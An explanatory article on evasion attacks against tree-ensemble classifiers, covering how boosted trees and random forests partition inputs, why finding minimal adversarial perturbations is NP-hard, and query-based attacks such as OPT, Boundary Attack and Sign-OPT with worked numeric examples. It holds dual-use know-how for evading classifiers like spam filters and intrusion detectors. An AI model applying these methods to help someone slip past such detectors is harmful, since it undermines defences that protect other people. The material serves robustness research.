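# Hard-label and black-box evasion attacks on tree-based classifiers

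## Tree ensembles, the attacker's access and the measure of success

An evasion attack is an attempt to change a trained classifier's prediction by slightly changing its input. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it passes a filter, or an intruder might alter the timing of network traffic until a detector classifies it as ordinary use. The altered input is an adversarial example if the model assigns it to a different class from the original. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks. Their outputs vary smoothly with their inputs, so an attacker who knows the network can calculate how to change the input.

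Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees, have no such slope to follow, but they can still be evaded. They are a standard choice for data in rows and columns, such as loan applications, laboratory results and traffic logs. *Ensembles*, a chapter in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, calls boosted trees an excellent model for such data. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) measured how much they had to alter images of handwritten digits to change the predictions of several kinds of model. Boosted trees and random forests were as accurate as the other models but needed the smallest changes. The researchers could read the trees, whereas an outside attacker usually has to work by submitting inputs and looking at the answers.

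### How an ensemble reaches a prediction

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time. Each internal node holds a feature and a threshold. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives a small example trained on measurements of iris flowers. The tree assigns a petal width of 0.80 cm or less to class 0, a width above that and up to 1.75 cm to class 1, and anything wider to class 2. Widening a petal from 1.0 to 1.7 cm doesn't change the prediction, but widening it from 1.75 to 1.76 cm does. To choose thresholds, the usual algorithm tries the midpoints between neighbouring values of each feature in the training data and keeps the split that best separates the classes.

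One tree is rarely accurate enough, so practitioners combine many. In gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT), each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the leaves an input reaches. For a two-class problem, a sigmoid function then converts the sum into a probability. Training adds one tree at a time, each chosen to reduce the error left by the earlier trees. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of features at each split. In the original design, each tree votes for a class. scikit-learn instead takes the share of training samples of each class in the leaf the input reaches, and averages these shares across the trees.

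XGBoost's tutorial *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained. Both send an input down every tree and combine the values in the leaves it reaches, so the difference between them matters less to an attacker than the separate names suggest.

Each split on the path to a leaf divides the input space at one value of one feature, so the inputs that reach that leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box may be unbounded in some directions. In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the inputs that share all of those leaves fill the overlap of the corresponding boxes. This overlap, called a cell, is also a box. Every input in a cell gets the same score because it reaches the same leaf in each tree.

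In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this picture to bound the number of cells an exhaustive search would have to check. K trees with at most n leaves each have at most n^K combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10^90 for 100 trees with eight leaves each. Most combinations correspond to no cell because their conditions are incompatible, as when one tree requires a feature to be below 2 and another requires it to be above 5. Chen and colleagues also derived a bound of the order of (2Kn)^d for d features, which is much smaller when d is small. With dozens of features and hundreds of trees, neither bound is small enough to make listing every cell practical.

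The gradient is zero inside a cell and undefined at a wall between cells with different scores. The standard gradient attacks on neural networks therefore have no usable gradient to follow, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes for random forests and XGBoost. Estimating a slope from the scores of two nearby inputs also usually fails, because both inputs tend to lie in the same cell.

### What the attacker can see

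NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a tree ensemble, the useful part of that knowledge is the list of thresholds and leaf values, which determine the location of every wall and the score in every cell. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works through queries, each consisting of one input submitted to the model and the answer it returns. NIST places various gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who has data similar to the training set and knows which features the model uses.

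Black-box attacks also differ in what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees a number for each class, such as a probability or a share of the votes. In a hard-label attack, also called decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class. A cloud service may return probabilities, while a spam filter either delivers the message or does not.

How much an attacker can learn from a score depends on the ensemble. In a boosted model, the probability rises whenever the sum of the leaf values rises, so an attacker who sees the probability to enough decimal places can recover the sum. A forest of 100 voting trees can only return multiples of one hundredth, and a change to the input that flips no tree's vote leaves the score unchanged. A forest that averages the class fractions in its leaves can return scores that change in finer steps, unless the trees have grown until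 every leaf holds a single class.

The attacker's main constraint is the number of queries. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, lists rate limits, slow responses and detection mechanisms among the factors that limit how often an attacker can query a model. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks and says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. That figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general and shouldn't be assumed to hold for trees, where a query that lands in the same cell as an earlier one returns no new information.

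### A two-tree ensemble

An ensemble of two trees with one split each is small enough to check by hand and already shows most of the difficulties. It takes two features, x1 and x2. Tree A gives +1 if x1 is above 3 and −1 otherwise. Tree B gives +1 if x2 is above 2 and −1 otherwise. The model adds a constant −1, and the label is the sign of the total. Two thresholds cut the plane into four cells:

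| Cell | Tree A | Tree B | Total | Label | Sigmoid of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | negative | 0.05 |
| x1 > 3, x2 ≤ 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | negative | 0.27 |
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | negative | 0.27 |
| x1 > 3, x2 > 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | positive | 0.73 |

Suppose the attacker starts at (0,0), where the total is −3, and wants the positive label. Moving 0.1, 1 or 1.9 in any direction leaves both the label and the exact score unchanged. An attacker who probes close to the starting point learns only that the point lies inside a cell, not which wall is nearer or what lies behind it.

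Larger moves give the two kinds of black-box attacker different information. If x1 goes from 0 to 3.5, the total rises from −3 to −1 and the probability of the positive class from 0.05 to 0.27. A score-based attacker sees that the move helped, keeps it, and tries x2 next. A hard-label attacker who submits the same input still gets the answer "negative". This attacker could test every value of x1 with x2 left at 0, then every value of x2 with x1 left at 0, and never see the label change, because it changes only when x1 and x2 are both past their thresholds.

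The usual measure of such partial progress is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. In this example, the two classes share a single total and the correct label is "negative", so the total with its sign reversed can serve as the margin. It is 3 at the start, 1 after one crossing and −1 after both. A score-based attacker can try to lower the margin step by step, while a hard-label attacker learns only its sign.

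### Measuring the size of a change

Changing a label is easy if any change will do. The attacker can submit a different input altogether, say a legitimate message in place of the spam. What makes an attack interesting is that the changed input stays close to the original, and perturbation size is the distance between the two. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the usual ways to measure it, which favour different kinds of change:

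- L1 adds up the changes in all features. It favours changes confined to a few features and also keeps their total small.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length. It favours small changes spread over more features.
- L-infinity is the largest change in any one feature. It lets every feature move as far as the one that moves most, at no extra cost.

They also use L0, which simply counts the features that changed.

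The minimal perturbation is the smallest perturbation size that changes the predicted class. For a model f, an original input x and a change δ, it is

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

In the two-tree ensemble, the attacker has to get x1 above 3 and x2 above 2. Starting from (0,0), the L2 distance to that region approaches √(3² + 2²) = √13, about 3.61, at the corner (3,2). The L-infinity distance approaches 3, the larger of the two moves, and the L1 distance approaches 5, their sum. The attacker has to move slightly farther than these distances because a value equal to the threshold goes left, so the corner still has the negative label. In practice the difference is tiny, since scikit-learn stores inputs to its trees as 32-bit numbers and the next such number above 3 is larger by about two ten-millionths.

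The two norms also differ in which points are optimal. Under L2, only the corner is optimal, because moving either feature further increases the distance. Under L-infinity, the change of 3 in x1 already sets the distance, so x2 can be anywhere from just above 2 to about 3 without increasing it. An attack that lands on (3.01, 2.9) is therefore almost optimal under L-infinity, but its L2 distance of about 4.18 is well above the minimum.

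None of these numbers measures whether a change is realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such distances suit tabular data less well than images, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture recognizable. Their example is a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature changes, but the applicant is now a higher risk, so a model that changes its decision is arguably right. Scaling also matters, since a change of 1 means something different for age in years than for income in euros.

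### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

For a single tree, the minimal perturbation is easy to compute if one can read the tree. Chen and colleagues go through the leaves that belong to another class, measure the distance from the input to each leaf's box, and take the smallest. They can compute each distance directly by moving every feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest edge and leaving the others unchanged. The same procedure would work for an ensemble, with cells in place of leaves, but there are too many cells to go through.

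Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives a positive total for any input is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can do it efficiently for every ensemble unless a whole family of problems widely believed to be hard can also be solved efficiently. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a classic logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has a form such as "this variable is true, or that one is false, or that third one is true".

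The encoding treats a feature above 0.5 as "true" and builds one tree for each clause. In each tree, the one leaf reached when the clause is violated has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and all the other leaves have the value +1. If every clause holds, the total is m. If even one fails, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive total exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Finding the nearest input with a different label is at least as hard, under any distance. In real attacks, the attacker often already has an example of the other class and so knows that such an input exists, but finding how near the nearest one lies is still hard.

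The result holds for ensembles in general, but simpler ones can be easier. In the two-tree example, each tree has one split. For ensembles of such trees, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gave an exact method under L-infinity that runs in time on the order of T log T for T trees. The method works because L-infinity limits each feature's change separately. Each feature can therefore move to whichever value within reach most lowers the correct class's score, regardless of the others, and finding that value takes little more than sorting the thresholds.

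Under L2 the features share one budget, and the problem is no longer easy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, proved that it is NP-complete even with one split per tree. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different weight and value into a bag of limited capacity. In the two-tree ensemble, the items are threshold crossings. Crossing tree A's threshold uses 3² = 9 of the squared L2 budget and raises the total by 2, while crossing tree B's uses 2² = 4 and also raises it by 2. The attacker needs a rise of more than 3 and so must cross both, which uses 13. The choice is trivial with two trees, but with several hundred there are far too many possible selections to check each one.

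### What an attack can and cannot establish

A successful attack finds an input with a different label, and the distance from the original input to that one is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. In the two-tree ensemble, an attack that stops at (4,4) shows that the minimum is at most 5.66 under L2, and a more careful one that stops at (3.1, 2.1) shows that it is at most 3.74. The true minimum is 3.61, but neither result shows how far its bound is above that value. If one attack finds smaller perturbations than another on the same model and inputs, it is the better attack on those inputs, but it may still be far from the best possible.

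A robustness guarantee requires a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Verification methods such as that of Chen and colleagues provide one, but they need access to the trees themselves. Queries alone cannot provide one for an unknown ensemble, because a narrow cell with another label could lie between the inputs an attacker has tried, however many there are.

A failed attack therefore proves nothing about robustness. For example, someone could test the two-tree ensemble by drawing random points from the square that extends 3.1 in each direction from (0,0). The adversarial examples in that square all have x1 between 3 and 3.1 and x2 between 2 and 3.1, a region that covers about one part in 350 of the area. A test of 100 random points has a 75% chance of finding no change of label. Exact solvers distinguish between failing to find an adversarial example and establishing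 that none exists. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) uses solvers that return an adversarial example, a finding that none exists within the chosen distance, or a notice that time ran out. A query attack that finds no adversarial example is comparable to a solver running out of time, because one may still exist.

It can take a lot of work to tell whether a model withstood an attack because the model is strong or because the attack is weak, as a recent case shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest and an XGBoost model to recognize malicious network traffic and let the attacker alter 42 of the 82 features. A score-based attack moved one feature at a time up or down by the full budget and kept each change that lowered the model's score. At the largest budget, which multiplies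 a typical feature by about five, the forest still caught 99.8% of the altered malicious traffic and XGBoost caught 99.3%.

That could have meant that the models were robust or that the attack had jumped over the cells where evasion was possible. Zaro next tried a search that read the thresholds and tested values on either side of them. The result was much the same, but this search also changed one feature at a time and could have missed combinations. An exact search by mixed-integer programming then established that, at the same budget, no evasion existed within the allowed changes for at least 98.8% of the tested attacks on the forest and 99.3% of those on XGBoost. The models were therefore robust under those limits, which surprised Zaro. The suggested reason, which has not yet been checked, is that many of the splits use features the attacker was not allowed to change. If so, we can infer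 little from the result about an attacker who is allowed to change more features.

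## Turning labels into a distance that can be minimized

A hard-label attacker can measure how far an input has to move in a given direction before its label changes, even though probes close to the original input reveal nothing. This distance is a number that varies with the direction. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) built an attack on this idea in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. The attacker picks a direction, measures the distance to the first label change, and then gradually adjusts the direction to shorten that distance.

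Later papers call this the OPT attack. Its main predecessor, Boundary Attack, took a random walk along the boundary between classes. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) published a fuller conference version, *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, with a better way to choose the starting direction. Because the method needs only labels, they could run it on boosted trees as well as neural networks.

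### The boundary distance

Let f be the model, x₀ the original input and y₀ its label. For a direction θ, which has one entry per feature, the boundary distance is

g(θ) = inf { λ > 0 : f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀ }.

Because θ is divided by its length ‖θ‖, g depends only on the direction of θ, so θ and 2θ have the same g. The attacker looks for the θ with the smallest g. If the attack must produce a particular class t, the condition becomes f = t.

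Every adversarial example lies in some direction from x₀, so the smallest value of g is exactly the minimal perturbation r*. Finding the best direction is still NP-hard for tree ensembles in general, but the reformulation helps in practice because it gives the attacker a distance to reduce.

Cheng and colleagues wrote g as a minimum. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an infimum instead, which fits trees better. A value equal to a threshold still follows the left branch, so there is often no smallest λ that changes the label, only a limit that the attacker can approach. The paper also sets g to infinity when no input along the ray (the half-line from x₀ in direction θ) has another label.

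Both details matter in the two-tree ensemble. Let φ be the angle between the direction and the x1 axis. A ray from (0,0) reaches x1 = 3 after a distance of 3/cos φ and x2 = 2 after 2/sin φ. The label changes once the ray has passed both thresholds, so for angles between 0 and 90 degrees

g(φ) = max(3/cos φ, 2/sin φ).

| Angle φ | g(φ) | Last threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 11.52 | x2 = 2 |
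| 20° | 5.85 | x2 = 2 |
| 30° | 4.00 | x2 = 2 |
| 33.7° | 3.61 | both together |
| 45° | 4.24 | x1 = 3 |
| 60° | 6.00 | x1 = 3 |
| 80° | 17.28 | x1 = 3 |

The smallest value of g is √13, at the angle that points to the corner (3,2). The function g is infinite at all other angles, from 90 to 360 degrees. An attacker who can measure g at 45 and 60 degrees can tell that 45 degrees is better, even though every input short of the boundary returns "negative".

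Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-label Attacks*, still minimized the same distance but added momentum to speed up the descent. They tested this on image-recognition networks, not on trees.

### Measuring the distance

For a new direction, the attacker first does a coarse search, querying points at regular steps along the ray until one has a different label. In the two-tree ensemble, with a direction of 45 degrees and a step of 0.5, the first eight queries return "negative". The ninth, at distance 4.5, returns "positive", so the boundary lies between 4 and 4.5. The attacker then does a binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Thirteen halvings shrink the interval from 0.5 to less than 0.0001, bringing the total to 22 queries.

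A coarse search along a ray with infinite g would never end. Cheng and colleagues point out that the attacker can avoid this by aiming at a known example of another class, because the label must change at or before that example. For images, the permitted range of pixel values also limits the search distance.

Later measurements take fewer queries because the attacker changes the direction only slightly and already has a good guess of the distance. The attacker first queries the point at the guessed distance along the new direction. If the point still has the original label, the attacker increases the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. Otherwise, the attacker decreases the distance by 1% at a time until the original label returns. This gives an interval with the original label at the near end and another label at the far end, which a binary search narrows to the chosen tolerance.

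The procedure returns the far end of the final bracket. This slightly overestimates the distance, but the point at that distance is adversarial, and the attacker can use it unchanged.

On trees, the returned value can also exceed g by much more than the tolerance. A coarse search misses any adversarial stretch of the ray that lies between its query points. The local procedure looks for a label change near v, which may not be the first one on the ray. In both cases, the returned value is still an upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

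### Descending without a gradient

Zeroth-order optimization minimizes a function by evaluating it, without access to its gradient. Cheng and colleagues chose the random gradient-free method of Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, which in their tests did better than adjusting one coordinate at a time. The attacker draws a random vector u with independent normally distributed entries, measures g at θ and at θ + βu, and computes

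ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u.

The fraction approximates the slope of g along u, so ĝ points along u if g rises in that direction and against u if g falls. The attacker updates θ to θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size, moving θ away from u in the first case and towards u in the second. Cheng and colleagues set the smoothing parameter β to 0.005 in all their experiments.

For example, an update on the two-tree ensemble might start at 45 degrees, where θ = (0.707, 0.707) and g = 4.243. If the draw is u = (1, −1), the probe direction is (0.712, 0.702), where g is 4.213. Dividing the change in g, −0.030, by 0.005 gives a slope of −5.94, so ĝ = (−5.94, 5.94). Subtracting a multiple of ĝ from θ increases the first entry of θ and decreases the second, which turns the direction towards the corner. The opposite draw, u = (−1, 1), gives nearly the same ĝ because both the slope and the vector change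 sign.

The step size η also matters. With η = 0.02, the new direction is about 35.5 degrees and g falls to 3.68. With η = 0.04, the direction goes past the corner and g rises above its starting value to 4.49. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a backtracking line search, in which the attacker tries different step sizes and measures g at each. The search uses extra queries, but they found that it made the attack more stable and saved them from tuning the step size by hand.

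The tolerance of the binary search matters because the attacker divides a small difference in distance by a small number. If each distance is accurate to 0.0001, the slope can be off by 0.0001/0.005 = 0.02, which is negligible beside 5.94. The error could reach 2 at a tolerance of 0.01, and at 0.03 it could be as large as the effect of the difference between the two directions' distances.

With many features, one random vector gives little information about the gradient. Cheng and colleagues found the estimate very noisy, so they averaged it over 20 random vectors. Even then, if g is smooth, the average lies at roughly 81 degrees to the true gradient with 784 features and about 50 degrees with 28. A step based on this average still goes downhill, but with 784 features it is mostly perpendicular to the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still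 lists high-dimensional search spaces as a weakness of attacks that try to recover a continuous gradient.

Cheng and colleagues also measured what the averaging buys, using a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Random vectors per estimate | Average L2 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0525 | 9,820 |
| 5 | 1.0550 | 59,901 |
| 10 | 1.0345 | 63,652 |
| 20 | 1.0112 | 126,486 |
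| 25 | 1.0098 | 146,516 |

Increasing the number of vectors from one to five halved the perturbation size. A further increase to 20 reduced it by another 4% and doubled the number of queries. An attacker with a limited number of queries might well stop at five, at least on a network like this one. The paper doesn't report the same test on trees.

Finally, the attacker needs a starting direction. In the conference version, the attacker draws 100 random directions and starts from the one with the smallest g. This works when many directions lead to another class, but it's less reliable when a label change requires several features to move in particular directions. If ten features must each move the right way, at most one random direction in 1,024 has all ten signs right, so 100 draws will usually include none. Starting toward a known example of another class avoids this problem.

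### The queries in one iteration

Suppose the current distance v is about 1, so that a 1% step gives a bracket of width 0.01. Narrowing it to 0.0001 takes seven halvings, since 2⁷ = 128 is just over 100. Each halving takes one query, and checking the two ends of the bracket takes two more, for a total of nine. The attacker already has g(θ) from the previous iteration and needs one new evaluation for each random vector, so 20 vectors take about 180 queries.

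The count grows with the distance and shrinks as the tolerance loosens. In the two-tree example, v is 4.24, the bracket is 0.042 wide, and the search needs nine halvings, so each evaluation takes 11 queries.

The line search adds to this count, and each of its evaluations often takes more queries because the direction changes more. When the step with η = 0.02 reduces g from 4.24 to 3.68, the attacker has to shrink the distance by 1% fifteen times before the original label returns. The bracket in the published procedure still extends to the old distance, so it is 0.59 wide and takes 13 halvings. Including the first query, one trial step takes 29 queries. Three trial steps at 10 to 30 queries each would bring the iteration's total to between 210 and 270.

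Most of these queries go into measuring 20 distances precisely, and the attacker then subtracts a nearly equal distance from each. *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs fewer queries because it uses only the sign of each difference, which takes one query to find.

### Is the distance continuous on trees?

The method assumes that a small change in direction produces a small change in distance. Cheng and colleagues described g as "usually continuous", even for a model whose output jumps. Their evidence for trees is a plot of a boosted model with two features, where g is continuous. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, also wrote that the distance is usually smooth within a local region. Ma and colleagues attributed the local continuity to decision boundaries being smooth and continuous. That explanation suits neural networks, but the boundary of a tree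 ensemble consists of flat pieces parallel to the axes, which meet at right angles and can end abruptly.

The shape of the cells makes it possible to work out what g looks like. Suppose a ray enters the adversarial region through a wall at threshold t of feature j. Then

g(θ) = |t − x₀ⱼ| · ‖θ‖ / |θⱼ|,

where x₀ⱼ is the original value of that feature. As long as nearby rays enter through the same wall, this formula holds and g is perfectly smooth. Trouble can only arise where the entry wall changes.

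At one kind of change, the two walls meet and g has a kink. The two-tree ensemble has one at 33.7 degrees, where g changes from 2/sin φ to 3/cos φ. g falls at 5.41 per radian just below that angle and rises at 2.40 per radian just above it, so it is continuous there but has no gradient. g also reaches its minimum at this kink. This happens whenever the nearest adversarial example differs from x₀ in two or more features, because the nearest point is then on an edge or corner. If only one feature has to change, the best direction is perpendicular to a wall and g is smooth around its minimum.

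The other kind of change in g is a jump. Suppose each tree has one more split, so that tree A returns +1 only when 3 < x1 ≤ 4, and tree B only when 2 < x2 ≤ 3. The adversarial region is now a box with sides of length 1. A ray from (0,0) hits it only if its slope, x2 divided by x1, lies between 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/3 = 1. This range spans about 18 degrees, or about one-twentieth of all directions. g is about 4.47 just inside the lower limit and about 4.24 just inside the upper limit, but infinite outside the range.

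The minimum is the same as before, but the descent now takes place between two slopes at which the distance jumps. Near the lower one, only a short stretch of the ray lies inside the box. At a slope of 0.52, the ray enters at 4.34 and leaves at 4.51, so a search with a step of 1 would query at 4 and 5 and miss the box.

In a larger ensemble, a ray that misses one adversarial box may hit another farther out, in which case the jump in g is finite. Suppose every input with x1 above 10 is also adversarial. As the ray's slope falls through 0.5, g jumps from 4.47 to 11.18. A probe that lands on the far side gives a slope estimate for g of about 1,300, so the other 19 probes contribute almost nothing to the averaged direction. That direction sensibly moves the attacker away from the jump, and the line search can shorten the step. Measuring g for that probe also takes 93 queries before the binary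 search starts, because the search goes from 4.47 past 11.18 in steps of 1%.

So g is not always continuous on trees. It is piecewise smooth, with kinks where adjoining walls meet and jumps where a ray moves past the edge of an adversarial region. How often an attack encounters the jumps depends on the model. One plot with two features is weak evidence about an ensemble with hundreds of trees, whose adversarial region may consist of many small boxes.

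There is also reason to expect the descent to make progress despite the kinks. Suppose the two-tree ensemble receives a third feature that neither tree uses. The direction (3, 2, 2) first changes the label at a distance of √17, about 4.12, compared with 3.61 for (3, 2, 0). The change in the third feature does not affect the label, so g falls smoothly as the attacker reduces it. Random directions contain many such unnecessary changes. With 784 features, a typical direction puts about 1/28 of its length into any one of them, so crossing a threshold 0.1 away takes a total move of about 2.8. Much of the early improvement on trees probably comes from removing changes that cross no useful threshold.

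L-infinity creates a different difficulty, because every slope from 2/3 to 1 in the two-tree ensemble gives the same g of 3. Cheng and colleagues found the maximum in this norm hard to optimize and replaced it with a smoother loss. The attacker fixes a budget, finds the first adversarial point on the ray, and sums the squared amounts by which its features exceed the budget. With a budget of 3.5, a slope of 0.5 leads to a point near (4,2) and a loss of 0.25. At a slope of 0.55 the loss is about 0.02, and just above 0.57 it reaches zero, so the attack has succeeded. This loss smooths the norm but not the model, so it still jumps when the ray moves past the edge of a box.

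### What the convergence theorem covers

Cheng and colleagues proved that the attack converges if g has a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that the gradients at any two directions differ by at most a constant L times the distance between those directions. With d features and a target δ, they require β to be at most δ/(dL) and each measured distance to be accurate to the order of βδ². The expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, then falls to δ² within on the order of d/δ² iterations. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), a survey, reports the same 1/δ² dependence for Nesterov and Spokoiny's method on smooth functions that need not be convex.

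Even for a smooth g, a small gradient does not identify the best direction, since descent can also stop at a local minimum. For trees, the smoothness condition fails. In the original two-tree ensemble, the gradient jumps at the kink, so no constant L exists. With θ kept at length 1, there is also no direction that meets the target for any δ below 2.40, because the slope of g is steeper than 2.40 at every angle where g is finite and has a gradient, even right next to the minimum.

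They also give a weaker bound for a g that has kinks but is still Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in direction. The number of iterations is then on the order of d²/δ³. Going from 28 features to 784 multiplies the first bound by 28 and the second by 784. Halving δ multiplies the first by four and the second by eight.

The weaker bound relies on smoothing g. Averaged over all random vectors u, the estimate ĝ equals the gradient of g_β, a smoothed version of g whose value at θ is the average of g over random directions around θ. This smoothed function has a gradient even where g has a kink. In the two-tree ensemble with β = 0.005, its minimum lies about 0.14 degrees from the true one, at a point where g is 3.612 rather than its minimum of 3.606, so the kink barely affects the result for this model.

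It can still make the descent slower. For a function whose slope is at most M, *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) shows that the gradient of the blurred version changes at a rate of at most M√(2d)/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is the width of the blur. A narrower blur stays closer to the original function, but it raises this limit, as do more features, and a higher limit means smaller steps in theory. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, shows a similar penalty for convex functions with kinks. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features if the method can obtain exact slopes, and to its square if the method has to use differences between values. On trees g need not be convex, so that result doesn't apply directly.

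Neither of the attack's bounds applies when the distance jumps. The capped ensemble violates the Lipschitz condition at both ends of its 18-degree window, and so would any ensemble in which a ray can miss an adversarial box. An attacker can still run the procedure, and every adversarial example it finds is genuine, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how good the final direction will be.

### Results on boosted trees

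Whether the method works on real ensembles therefore has to be tested by experiment. Cheng and colleagues trained two boosted models with LightGBM, a widely used library. The first classified MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, with 98.09% accuracy, using 100 trees of at most 100 leaves each. The second was trained on HIGGS, a two-class dataset of simulated particle collisions with 28 features. It had 255 trees of at most 500 leaves each and an AUC of 0.8457, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neither model had a limit on tree depth.

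The attack only had to produce some wrong label. Cheng and colleagues reported the average L2 perturbation at three query budgets:

| Dataset | Average queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.3458 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.2179 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.1704 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.6113 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.5576 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.5505 |

These changes are small: an L2 distance of 0.55, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, would alter each pixel by about 2% of the range from black to white. Labels alone were enough to find close adversarial examples for ensembles with thousands of leaves, despite the kinks and possible jumps.

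The query budgets are large, though. Each gradient estimate takes 180 queries, so 4,229 queries allow at most 23 iterations and 29,598 allow at most 164, even before counting the queries used for starting directions and line searches. NIST's figure for recent black-box attacks in general is fewer than 1,000 queries, which would allow about five iterations.

Extra queries also helped more on HIGGS than on MNIST. On HIGGS, seven times as many queries halved the perturbation size, and the last increase in the budget still reduced it by 22%. On MNIST, six times as many queries reduced it by only 10%, and the last increase by just over 1%. The attack may have nearly reached the minimal perturbation on MNIST, or it may have stalled at a larger one. *BOSH* (2019) supports the second explanation, because it found smaller perturbations on LightGBM models for both datasets by starting from many directions.

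Cheng and colleagues could not settle this because they ran no white-box attack on the trees. They did run one on their neural networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the network's gradient. With the largest query budget, OPT's average perturbation on MNIST was 1.011, against 0.992 for the white-box attack, a gap of 2%. The gap was 43% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 61% on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Because the gap varies so much between networks, the MNIST result can't be used to estimate how close OPT came on trees.

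Kantchelian and colleagues had already developed an exact attack on trees, but it can take a very long time on large ensembles. Chen and colleagues, in their work on robust trees, ran it alongside the L-infinity version of OPT. On every boosted model where the exact attack finished, its average perturbation was smaller than OPT's. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, found the same on single decision trees for all nine of their datasets.

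## Estimating the search direction from one label per probe

The OPT attack uses about nine queries to measure each distance. Checking only whether the distance is shorter or longer in a neighbouring direction takes one query. Two attacks from 2019, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, base their search on such one-query tests. Both were designed to improve on an older method, Boundary Attack, which also submits one input at a time but gets no information from many of the answers.

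### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start from any input that already has another label, however far it is from the original. For images, random noise will often do. The attacker then walks towards the original in small random steps:

1. Draw a random vector and scale its length to a fraction δ of the current distance.
2. Add it to the current point and adjust the result so that its distance from the original stays the same. Query this point.
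3. If it is still adversarial, move it towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance and query again.
4. Keep the new point if it is adversarial. Otherwise return to the old one.

Suppose the walk on the two-tree ensemble has reached (3.05, 4), which is 5.03 from the original at (0, 0). A sideways move of 0.05 radians towards the x1 axis leads to (3.25, 3.84), which is adversarial. A 2% step towards the original then leads to (3.18, 3.77) and reduces the distance to 4.93. The opposite sideways move leads to (2.85, 4.15), where the label is "negative", so the attacker discards that move.

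If the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should stay adversarial. The attacker shrinks the sideways step size δ when the share is much lower than half and enlarges it when the share is higher. The attacker adjusts ε, the size of the step toward the original input, in a similar way, and stops when ε is close to zero.

Boundary Attack's final perturbations are small, but it needs many queries to find them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on an MNIST network, it took 143,357 queries to reach an average L2 distance of 1.109, while OPT reached 1.049 with 51,683. One reason is that Boundary Attack discards failed moves without using the information they provide. The failure at (2.85, 4.15), for example, shows that the opposite move is probably a good one.

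### The one-query test

Sign-OPT keeps OPT's goal of finding the direction θ with the smallest boundary distance g(θ). The attacker measures g(θ) once, then submits the point at that same distance along a slightly different direction θ + εu, where ε is now a small smoothing parameter. If the point is adversarial, the boundary along the new direction is nearer. If it still has the original label y₀, the boundary is farther away:

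sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) = +1 if f(x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖) = y₀, and −1 otherwise.

In the two-tree ensemble, a ray with slope 1 meets the boundary at a distance of 4.243. At that distance, a ray with slope 0.9 reaches about (3.15, 2.84), which is adversarial, so the lower slope is better. A ray with slope 1.1 reaches about (2.85, 3.14), where x1 is too small, so the higher slope is worse. The attacker doesn't need to know the true distances, which are 4.04 and 4.46.

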